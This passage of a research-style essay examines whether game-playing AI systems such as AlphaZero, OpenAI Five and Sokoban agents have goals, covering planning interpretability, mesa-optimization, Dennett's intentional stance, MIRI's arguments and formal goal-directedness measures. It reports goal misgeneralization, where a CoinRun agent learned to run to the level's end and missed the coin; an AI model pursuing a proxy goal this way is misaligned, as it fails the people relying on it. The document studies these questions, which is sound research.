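Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's state at each square of the board and predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets.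 The network sometimes starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network kept working on its plan.

They then interfered with the plans in 200 levels they had built with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. In the network's internal state, they marked the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never step on, and marked the first step of the long route as its next direction. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Rerouting a box succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32%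 for random changes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same type produces these routes. Parts of its memory, called path channels, each stand for movement in one direction, and a high value at a square means that the box or the agent will move that way from there. The network first marks squares next to the boxes and the targets. It then extends the routes a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. A wall produces negative values that travel back along a route and erase it, and where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers repeatedly wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining channels.

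Their most interesting result about goals is that the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The agent lost 0.1 for every step in training, so a network that had learned the reward faithfully should value a short route more than a long one. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because a short route joins up sooner and then suppresses its rival. The researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer of two paths. Its preference for short routes mostly agreed with the reward but came from a mechanism that doesn't count steps.

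Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Evan Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. The label seems fair as a description of the search, because the network generates routes, discards bad ones and acts on what is left, and nobody programmed it to. But its goal is only to get boxes to the target squares on the current board.

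### How far this reaches OpenAI Five

The Sokoban agents resemble OpenAI Five in the ways that matter most to Ngo's judgement. All are recurrent networks that learned from rewards, including rewards for things other than finishing the task, and none has a built-in search algorithm. This kind of training can therefore produce real planning. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network of a different design and in a network trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man.

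The games are very different, though. A Sokoban board is small and entirely visible, and nothing on it moves unless the agent moves it. The network's memory is laid out like the board, so it can mark a route square by square. OpenAI Five played games hundreds of times longer, against opponents it often could not see, and its LSTM compressed the whole situation into one list of numbers. Bush and colleagues say it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Someone could test OpenAI Five's network more directly by altering its internal prediction that a hero will join an attack and checking whether the hero still joins.

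Ngo's "probably" was a reasonable guess in 2020, when there was little evidence about how such networks worked internally. The assumption that a network without search acts by reflex is now less safe, and OpenAI Five may well have chosen some of its actions for their predicted effects. The other half of his judgement, that the system did not understand its objective, has held up better. That objective was a discounted sum of rewards, which were partly shared among teammates and shrank as the game went on. The value function estimated this sum during training, but there is no evidence that the policy treated either the sum or victory as a goal.

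### An agent that ran past the coin

Ngo's distinction also allows for a system that has its own goal, but the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, gives the best-known early example, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

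During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two was being rewarded.

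The result doesn't by itself show that the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level. It might have learned a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this in their definition, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns a low reward and a goal-directed policy explains its behaviour better than one without goals does. The 2026 paper points out that they defined goal-directedness formally but never said what counts as a low reward.

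One remedy is to vary the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, which was enough for it to find coins anywhere. Another approach leaves the training levels unchanged. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and learned to go for the coin.

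More recent work tries to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one kind of object, or first one kind and then another. It proposes that a few hidden variables, which change predictably over training, explain what the agents pursue in unfamiliar environments. The idea comes from psychological models of how animals learn associations.

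AlphaZero is less prone to this kind of error because the rules fix how its search scores a finished game. Its network may misjudge the chance of winning from an unfamiliar position, but that doesn't give it a different target. OpenAI Five is closer to the CoinRun agent, since gold, towers and victory usually went together in its training games, much as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun.

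## Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

Experiments on the inside of a network are slow, and researchers have done them on only a few game-playing systems. Another approach ignores the inside and counts a system as wanting something if assuming so helps to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess computer as his main example. He imagines an opponent who is trying to predict the computer's next move and can take any of three "stances" towards it.

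In the **physical stance**, the opponent predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, following the signals through its circuits. This would work in principle but take an enormous amount of work. People mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't respond.

In the **design stance**, the opponent assumes that every part of the program works as designed, and uses its instructions to predict its moves. This is easy with the noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table, because the opponent can look up the same entry.

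In the **intentional stance**, the opponent predicts the move that a rational player with the computer's goals and information would make. This assumes that the program works as designed and that the design is good for reaching those goals.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from how they were designed (the "design stance"), and that an opponent did better to treat the machine much like an intelligent human. He uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way.

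### What the supposition predicts

Silver and colleagues report that in its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move. Deriving one move from the code would therefore mean working through about 4.8 million positions. The only practical way to do that is to run the program, which amounts to having AlphaZero choose the move.

A chess player who assumes AlphaZero is trying to win can often predict its next move in seconds. If the opponent captures AlphaZero's queen and AlphaZero can capture the opponent's queen in return, it will almost certainly do so. If only one move avoids checkmate, it will play that move. The player does not need to know about neural networks, and the same predictions work for Stockfish, which is programmed quite differently.

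Most moves are harder to predict. Dennett notes that the goal may not favour any single move, and that the opponent may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. A club player could not have guessed many of AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices. Results are easier to predict. Someone who expected AlphaZero not to lose would have been right in 994 of its 1,000 later games against Stockfish.

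The prediction also depends on assuming the right goal. According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, people first revise what they think the system knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later doubt its rationality. When AlphaGo gave up points in its match with Lee Sedol, some commentators doubted its rationality immediately because they assumed it wanted to win by a large margin. They would have expected such moves from a player that cares only about winning. "It wants points" and "it wants to win" are therefore different hypotheses, and a system's moves can be evidence for one over the other.

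As Dennett himself says, successful predictions of this kind don't confirm any particular picture of the system's design. The noughts-and-crosses program that searches and the one that uses a table are the same intentional system, because they always play the same moves. Dennett describes talk of goals as a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must later repay by finding the mechanism that produces the behaviour. AlphaZero's tree search provides most of that mechanism, since it shows where the program compares outcomes. Nobody has found the equivalent mechanism in OpenAI Five.

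Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether the computer *really* has desires, since his definition requires only that ascribing them works. His later essay *True Believers*, as summarized in the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, takes the firmer position that the patterns people call beliefs and desires are objectively there in behaviour, although an observer has to take the intentional stance to see them. On this view, having a belief is nothing more than being reliably predictable from that stance.

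### Stich and the player who makes mistakes

Real players make mistakes that ideal players wouldn't. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) argues that the intentional stance therefore fails as an account of ordinary wanting and believing. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. But a perfectly rational system can't be bad at sums, so Dennett's account can't coherently describe the boy this way.

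Dennett had accepted part of the point, writing that people do predict lapses, as when a spectator says that a chess player will forget about your knight once you move the queen. He thought such predictions rested on rough generalizations about human frailty, and that a rigorous version would belong to the design stance or the physical stance.

The Leela network that preferred a pawn capture to checkmate is a good test of this. If it wants to win, we would expect it to choose the checkmate. Lin and colleagues explained its actual choice as the result of too much weight on defence, which is a design-stance explanation, as Dennett would expect. Stich would reply that nobody talks this way about people. We say that a player overlooked the mate but still wanted to win. Stich seems to be right about this.

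To repair this, he considers starting from perfect rationality and then allowing for specific defects, such as a poor memory or weak reasoning. Dennett's later essay takes much the same approach. This accommodates players who blunder, but someone still has to decide how many defects to allow, and allowing enough of them would make the account fit any behaviour.

Stich argues instead that we describe other minds by comparing them with our own, so we can attribute beliefs to others despite familiar mistakes, but not when the mistakes become too strange. This fits people well but gives odd results for chess programs. Leela tends to give away pieces in won endgames, which looks strange to a human player, but its objective doesn't penalise this. Comparing Leela with himself might mislead a spectator into saying that it didn't want to win.

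Stich's other disagreement with Dennett matters more for machines. He holds that beliefs and desires are internal states that help to cause behaviour, so learning how something works inside could show that it has none. Dennett had admitted that it would be unsettling to learn that some people were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asks why it would be, if the puppets were as predictable as before. Similarly, the noughts-and-crosses table plays like a program that wants to win, and on Dennett's account that is enough for it to want to win. For Stich the table's contents matter, and nothing in them works like a desire.

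### Steering the board into checkmate

In a 2023 forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares proposes a test that doesn't assume rationality. He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. He makes no claim about its internal states. He illustrates the test with an example borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

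Soares thinks that good chess play already shows some of this kind of wanting. A program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, as though it had that goal. He thinks fuller wanting differs from this in degree. He introduced the definition to argue that AI systems will show more wanting as they get better at long tasks, but the definition doesn't depend on that argument. A system can also want, in this sense, something other than what it was selected for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they want good meals and friends, and they invented birth control.

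Under Dennett's test, a system has a goal if an observer finds it useful to suppose that it does. Soares's test concerns what the system brings about, so the result depends on which obstacles the tester includes. AlphaZero passes easily if the obstacles are an opponent's legal moves. But if somebody takes one of its rooks off the board while the opponent is thinking, AlphaZero will evaluate the new position and play on. It won't object or try to get the rook back, because it has no move for either. It therefore fails if the tester counts the rook's removal as an obstacle.

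MIRI, where Soares works, uses chess as its standard illustration. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome, which does not require human-like desires or emotions. The essay lists three signs of this behaviour in Stockfish. Stockfish never drops its goal or goes easy out of mercy, whatever its opponent does. It is flexible about means, changing its plans at once when something blocks them. It also plans ahead, anticipating obstacles and preparing feints.

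*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Stockfish in the same way and then adds a claim about where wanting comes from. Kraus quotes its key sentence about a mind: "if it is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". A successful chess engine will protect its queen, for example, because doing so helps it win. Stockfish is a poor example of the claim about training, because much of what looks like wanting comes from the search for winning lines that its developers wrote. The same is true of AlphaZero. OpenAI Five would be a better example, since training produced all of its play during a match apart from a few scripted decisions.

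### "Chess bots do not have goals"

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* replies to arguments like these, mainly those in *The Problem*. It first argues that a chess program gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing once training is over, so it is odd to say that the program is trying to win.

This is true of any frozen network, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The noughts-and-crosses program that searches to the end of the game has never received a reward, yet it picks moves by comparing wins with losses.

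The author also says that a chess bot doesn't know that the boards it receives come from the same game. That claim is too strong for AlphaZero, whose input includes the seven previous positions and the number of moves played.

If its opponent makes an illegal move, the bot doesn't claim the game or cheat in return, as a player bent on winning would. Dennett can reply that a prediction from the intentional stance is always relative to the system's information and constraints. AlphaZero's input can't represent the fact that the opponent has just cheated, and its output has no way to complain, so even a perfectly rational player in its position would do nothing. This answer is fair but a little too convenient, because a similar appeal to missing information could defend the idea that a thermostat wants the household to be happy but can't find out about anything except the temperature.

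AlphaZero doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes, but some of its successors do. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. A player who starts without a queen should lose against good play, so winning depends on the opponent's errors. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes a network trained specifically for such games. The project's earlier odds bots had already played at or above strong grandmaster level without a knight, and at a rating of 2000 to 2700 without a queen, depending on the time limit.

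*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) also changes the search. AlphaZero's search keeps shifting its visits towards whichever replies turn out well for the opponent. Joshi's version does this for only a set number of visits at each of the opponent's turns. After that, it keeps sampling replies in the same proportions, even if some of them turn out to be terrible.

Suppose Leela sets a trap, and the first ten visits to the opponent's turn split six to four between a natural capture and a better, quieter reply. Deeper search shows that the capture is worth +0.9 to Leela and the quiet reply −0.5. An ordinary search would move almost all its visits to the quiet reply, and the trap's value would fall towards −0.5. With the proportions frozen at six to four, the value settles at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.34, so the trap remains attractive.

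Joshi tested both searches without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With more time, the ordinary search got worse and played more like a top engine in normal chess, which expects top-class replies. The new search also gained the online bots about 150 rating points against human players. So a program can come to bait its opponents through a different assumption about who they are, without any change in what counts as winning. Dennett made a similar point in 1971, when he wrote that his prediction of the computer's move might depend on whether it knew that he couldn't see four moves ahead.

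The last example is that chess bots don't seek out more games in order to win more. The odds bots don't either; they wait for people to challenge them. The 2024 bot even declines every rematch, because the website, Lichess, swaps the colours for a rematch and the bot would then face a starting position it doesn't support. An observer who didn't know this might think the bot prefers to stop after a win.

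### Many goals that fit the same moves

These examples rest on a more general argument, that many different goals would produce the same legal moves. A program that cared only about this game and one that cared about all its future games would both try to checkmate you today. Only a few of these goals would look like trying to win in the wider world, and the author sees nothing in training that would favour those few. Any part of the network that dealt with the world outside the board would be wasted, because it would not improve the moves.

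This argument is the best part of the post. The CoinRun agent had the same problem, since reaching the coin and reaching the wall had always earned it the same reward. But the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the title. It gives a reason not to expect goals beyond the game, but no reason to doubt that the system has a goal within it.

In the comments, the author defines a goal-oriented system as one whose utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes for it, has a simple description. The author argues that "trying to win" fails this test because the bot ignores so many actions that would help it win. The same reasoning would apply to people. A tournament player also passes up ways of winning, such as bribing her opponent or entering only weak tournaments, yet nobody concludes that she isn't trying to win. If we describe her goal as winning by fair play, we could likewise describe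 AlphaZero's as winning the current game by legal moves. That description is also simple, and it predicts both what AlphaZero does on the board and that it does nothing elsewhere. The author partly allows for this, saying that the bot either isn't goal-oriented or has a goal very different from plain winning.

The MIRI staff member who replied holds that chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". Developers can list a small set of outputs in advance and check that none could do serious harm. AlphaZero can output only moves, and no chess move is dangerous. Nobody can do this for everything a general system might write or do. The staff member had also never heard anyone say that enough optimization would make a chess bot dangerous, a belief the post's author had attributed to Yudkowsky and others.

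This position also has a drawback. If Stockfish pursues a goal relentlessly and is perfectly safe, then relentless pursuit of a goal is not dangerous by itself, and Stockfish is no evidence of danger. The staff member more or less accepts this, and says the example was meant to answer two common objections, that AI will never beat people at thinking and that it will never pursue one aim robustly over a long time. A chess engine does answer those, at least for aims that last one game. The worry then depends entirely on what happens when a system has many more possible outputs.

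The author doubts that the number of outputs is what counts, and points to the narrowness of the training instead. A language model can write anything, but the author says that one trained to play chess may get good at chess and still won't acquire a desire to win that shows in its other actions or in how it describes itself. The two sides disagree about how such a model would behave, and neither side's definition of a goal can settle that.

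### Losing to a better player

Soares's definition and MIRI's both tie wanting to results. adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, raises a difficulty for such accounts. People can predict that AlphaGo will win at Go, so they say that it aims to win. Against AlphaZero it will consistently lose, but it would be strange to say that it has stopped trying to win, since nothing in the program has changed. A beginner also loses most games, and doesn't seem any less intent on winning than a master.

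The match results support the same point. Silver and colleagues report that after eight hours of training on Go, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It then won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaGo Zero searched for a win in the same way in the games it lost as in those it won.

AlphaZero's design shows why a system's goal and its skill at reaching that goal can vary separately. If its developers cut the simulations from 800 a move to ten, it would play much worse but still score a win as +1. If they instead swapped the scores for winning and losing and retrained it, it would become expert at losing.

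Someone who sees only the results could confuse this expert loser with a beginner, as both lose nearly every game. An easier chance to win would separate them. If an opponent blunders into a checkmate in one move, the beginner will usually take the win if he notices it, and the expert loser will avoid it. This suggests a more charitable reading of Soares's definition, in which a player who overcomes only small obstacles still steers towards winning, but in a smaller range of situations. On this reading, AlphaGo keeps its goal when it plays AlphaZero, because it would beat nearly everyone else. The amount of wanting also depends on skill, which suits Soares's purpose of forecasting what a system will bring about, but doesn't match what people mean when they say that a beginner wants to win just as much as a stronger player.

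adamShimi proposed to measure the trying separately, under the name "focus". The method begins by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. It then collects all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including the half-trained ones. A system's focus is higher the closer its own policy is to some member of this collection. A mediocre Go program that is partway through its training is in the collection, so it has full focus on winning despite its losses.

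It is hard to decide which policies belong in the collection. If it includes policies with no training at all, then it includes every possible policy, and everything has full focus on every goal. adamShimi's tentative remedy was to require enough training to update the value of every state at least once. A commenter objected that a program which had visited every position in Go would be extremely strong, which would make the measure depend on competence again. Rohin Shah gave an example of the same problem. A person who likes sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. Policies that had already learned about every fruit would have avoided it, so the measure would count the person as less directed towards sweetness for not knowing something he could not have known.

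Another commenter on the post, xuan, described a method that infers an agent's goal from the attempt itself. It models the agent as a planner that searches for a limited time, using an imperfect sense of which situations are promising, and then acts on a partial plan. The method then infers which goal would make such a planner act as the agent did, even when the agent fails or has to turn back. In experiments, it inferred goals more accurately than an established method, including from failed attempts. The model would suit AlphaZero well, because AlphaZero runs a limited number of simulations and its network is fallible. The method would also attribute the same goal to AlphaGo whether it was playing Lee Sedol or AlphaZero.

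## Measures of goal-directedness applied to a game program

Since 2018, several research groups, most with members at DeepMind, have proposed formulas to measure how much it helps to suppose that a system has a goal, which Dennett's test does not quantify. These formulas can give different results for the same chess program.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation of probability. An observer watches a system and weighs two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. If it is a "device", the observer describes it directly, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. If it is an "agent", the observer names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for that goal, with some unknown rate of error. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

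$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, assign to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the device explanations.

"Agents and Devices" uses AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without any search, as an informal example. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. The paper calculates the odds that a system is an agent rather than a device only for a small grid, where a triangle moved among four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon,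 although 36 would have been enough.

The formulas from these experiments also apply to a board game. Suppose winning is the only goal the observer considers, and a program meets ten different positions, each with four legal moves of which one wins. It plays the winning move every time. If the program is an agent, this record has a probability of 1/11, averaged over all possible error rates. If it is a device that needs a separate habit for each position, each move has a probability of 1/4, and the whole record has a probability of about one in a million. The odds are roughly 95,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the program had met the *same* position ten times and played the same winning move, one habit would explain all ten moves, and the odds would be only 26 to 1.

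The result also depends on what the observer knows, even when the moves are the same. Someone who had seen the noughts-and-crosses program's lookup table could include that exact table among the possible devices. If they gave it half of the weight they assign to devices, a perfect record over ten such positions would leave the probability that the program is an agent at about 15%. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

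### Changing the world to see if the policy changes

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but nobody thinks it is trying to stop the water. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

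The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on a patch of ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. Experiments like this can show which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

The test separates the two noughts-and-crosses programs, which Dennett treats as the same intentional system. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program will avoid three in a row as soon as it has the new rules, but the table will keep giving the old moves.

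Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, but that the training process is one, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way. An existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. By this definition, OpenAI Five's network was not an agent when it beat the world champions, but the network together with its ten months of training was.

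AlphaZero is a mixed case because its search uses the rules of the game. If its developers changed the rules to count stalemate as a win but did not retrain the program, it would play for stalemate whenever its simulations reached one. Its network would still evaluate every other position under the old rules, so the program would adapt near the end of a game but hardly at all in the opening.

Kenton and colleagues also have a test for whether an outcome matters to an agent in itself or only as a means. The experimenter removes the outcome's effects on everything else, then checks whether the policy still responds to changes in how to obtain it. Suppose gold in Dota 2 no longer bought anything, and the developers moved the places where heroes could collect it. A retrained OpenAI Five would presumably learn to go to the new places, because collecting gold earned a reward whether or not it helped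 to win. A retrained AlphaZero would have no such reason to capture a queen if captures stopped affecting the result.

This seems to show that gold was one of OpenAI Five's goals and that capturing queens was never one of AlphaZero's, but the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the reward is one of them, cutting the link from gold to reward would stop the policy from pursuing gold, so only the reward would count as a goal. Kenton and colleagues point out that leaving a goal out of the model makes the variables that lead directly to it appear to be goals instead.

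### A score for one chess move

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction to measure degrees of goal-directedness. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, captures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain outcome than by guessing at random.

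The measurer first picks the decisions to examine and a utility function, $U$, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success that is possible, the measurer then builds a model player that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. This covers weak players as well as perfect ones and assumes nothing about them except how well they do. The score uses whichever of these model players best predicts the real one:

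$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the real player's policy, $\pi'$ is a model player, $D$ is a decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options at $D$. The logarithms are natural.

Suppose a chess position has four legal moves, one of which wins, and $U$ is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A player who always finds the win matches a model player that gives the winning move probability 1, so the score is ln 1 − ln ¼ = ln 4, or about 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this is the highest possible score for one decision with four options.

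Now take a player who finds the win 70% of the time and otherwise errs evenly. The best model player gives the winning move a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, so the score is

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.25} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.72 - 0.27 = 0.45 .$$

The same calculation for other players gives these scores:

| How often the player finds the win | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 |
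| 90% | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.45 |
| 25% (random moves) | 0 |
| 0% | 0.29 |

The drop from 1.39 to 0.95 is steep for a player who errs one time in ten, because any model that predicts good play gives mistakes a low probability. Which bad moves the player chooses doesn't affect the score. A player who errs 30% of the time would score 0.45 even if they always made the same bad move, since the model players spread their mistakes evenly.

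The last row shows a player who never wins, such as an AlphaZero trained to lose. This player scores higher than a random one because the measure counts steering away from an outcome as well as steering towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such players a negative score instead. The score is only 0.29 because a random player also avoids the one winning move three times in four. A player who always wins in a position where three of the four moves win also scores 0.29. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small grid world, where the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as they enlarged the goal from one square to three, although it rose slightly, to 18.9, for a goal of four squares.

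The score adds up over decisions, so longer games can have much higher scores. With 40 decisions and 30 legal moves at each, the maximum is 40 × ln 30, or about 136. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, and a long game offers more opportunities to collect that evidence. The higher maximum therefore doesn't mean that a chess program can want to win a hundred times as much as a program facing one position with four moves. Nobody could calculate the score exactly for a whole game of chess. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 40 squares in their experiments, and they warn that larger problems may be intractable.

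### Effort compared with ability

A player's score on this measure falls as its play gets worse, so a beginner who is trying hard scores below a master who is barely trying. adamShimi had raised the same problem by pointing out that AlphaGo doesn't stop trying to win when it loses to AlphaZero. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with it by comparing a system with its own abilities. They define goal-directedness as

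$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random play}}{\text{best result with these abilities} - \text{result of random play}},$$

where each result is an expected return. A score of 1 means that the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Suppose random moves always lose to a certain club player, averaging −1, and the best average a particular beginner could get with what she knows is −0.6. If she averages −0.6, her score is 0.4/0.4 = 1, even though she loses most of her games. If she is distracted and averages −0.8, her score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

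The hard part is finding out what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues divided larger tasks into smaller ones and tested each separately. They asked eight language models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The models estimated heights fairly well when that was the whole task, but every model took fewer measurements when it was only the first step towards building a tower, and most built worse towers than they could have. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full goal-directedness.

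For chess, one could give a player puzzles and check whether it finds the same moves during a game. People often don't, and a language model might not either. But a chess engine runs the same program in both cases, with at most small differences in its input, so its score would be close to 1 almost by construction. The noughts-and-crosses table would also score close to 1, because a table has no ability that it could fail to use. The measure is most useful for systems whose effort can vary. AlphaGo Zero would score slightly lower than other game programs because it occasionally resigns by mistake.

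### Choosing what to measure

All four methods need someone to specify an outcome or a set of possible goals. Orseau and colleagues used four balloons as the possible goals, and Kenton and colleagues need a list of variables. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they say their method does not cover goals the model may have acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short.

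The choice of outcome can settle the result in advance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the outcome is the system's own actions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, provided the measurer allows enough utility functions. A chess program that always played the first legal move in alphabetical order would be maximally directed towards playing that move. The set of decisions matters as much. In the four-move position, a measurer who counted the choice of square but not the choice of piece would get a different score.

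This matters most for goals that go beyond one game. Suppose the measured outcome is the number of games the program will win tomorrow. None of the four moves affects this number, so every policy does equally well, the only model player left is the random one, and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 for any outcome a system cannot influence. A program that cared only about tomorrow's games would therefore get the same score as a program that was indifferent to them.

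If the outcome is the total number of wins today and tomorrow, the player who always finds the winning move still scores 1.39, the same as for winning today, because tomorrow's expected wins add the same amount to every option and adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the score. So the move is equally good evidence for wanting to win this game and for wanting to win as many games as possible, but it is no evidence about wanting to win tomorrow's games when they are considered on their own.

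Distinguishing the goal of winning today's game from the goal of maximizing total wins requires a choice in which they conflict, such as an offer of ten easy games tomorrow in exchange for losing today. A program that always refuses would score ln 2, or about 0.69, for winning today's game. It would also score 0.69 for total wins, because the measure scores consistently wrong choices as highly as consistently right ones. Only the version of the measure that allows negative scores would give −0.69 for total wins, which would show that the program was not trying to maximize them.

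A chess engine never has to choose between the result of one game and the results of others, so a million of its games provide no evidence for or against a cross-game preference. Kenton and colleagues' method allows an experimenter to change the world so that one game's result affects the next, but a frozen engine has no input that would reflect the change, so the question would remain open even if it went on playing as before. AlphaZero's design is better evidence that it lacks such a preference, because its search compares only positions within the current game.

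### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, these measures only show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Their most important argument is about how precisely to state a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to decide which version the system is pursuing.

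They also argue that the simplest models leave out other agents. When two mice compete for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The same problem arises in chess, though not in the four-move position, where the win was immediate. Earlier in a game, whether a move wins depends on the opponent's replies, and a trap that beats a weak player may lose to a strong one. A measurer can fix the opponent, for example by using one version of Stockfish at one setting, but the score then applies only to games against that opponent.

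Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is good evidence that goals have no common signature in raw weights, but much weaker evidence against the kind of research that found look-ahead in Leela and routes in the Sokoban agents, because those experiments studied one network at a time.

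In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) count a policy as more goal-directed if it looks like the product of a *sparse* reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. They expect such rewards to favour policies that consider distant consequences. By this standard, AlphaZero, which learned only from final results, would probably be more goal-directed than OpenAI Five, which received rewards throughout the game. This remains a guess, because Xu and Rivera tested their method on small artificial environments, simple video games and a language model.

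Defenders of these measures can reply that a measure can depend on a choice without being subjective. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but we don't call speed subjective. Once the outcome and the decisions are fixed, anyone who does the calculation for the four-move position will get 1.39. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the choice of variables as a frame in which to model the system.

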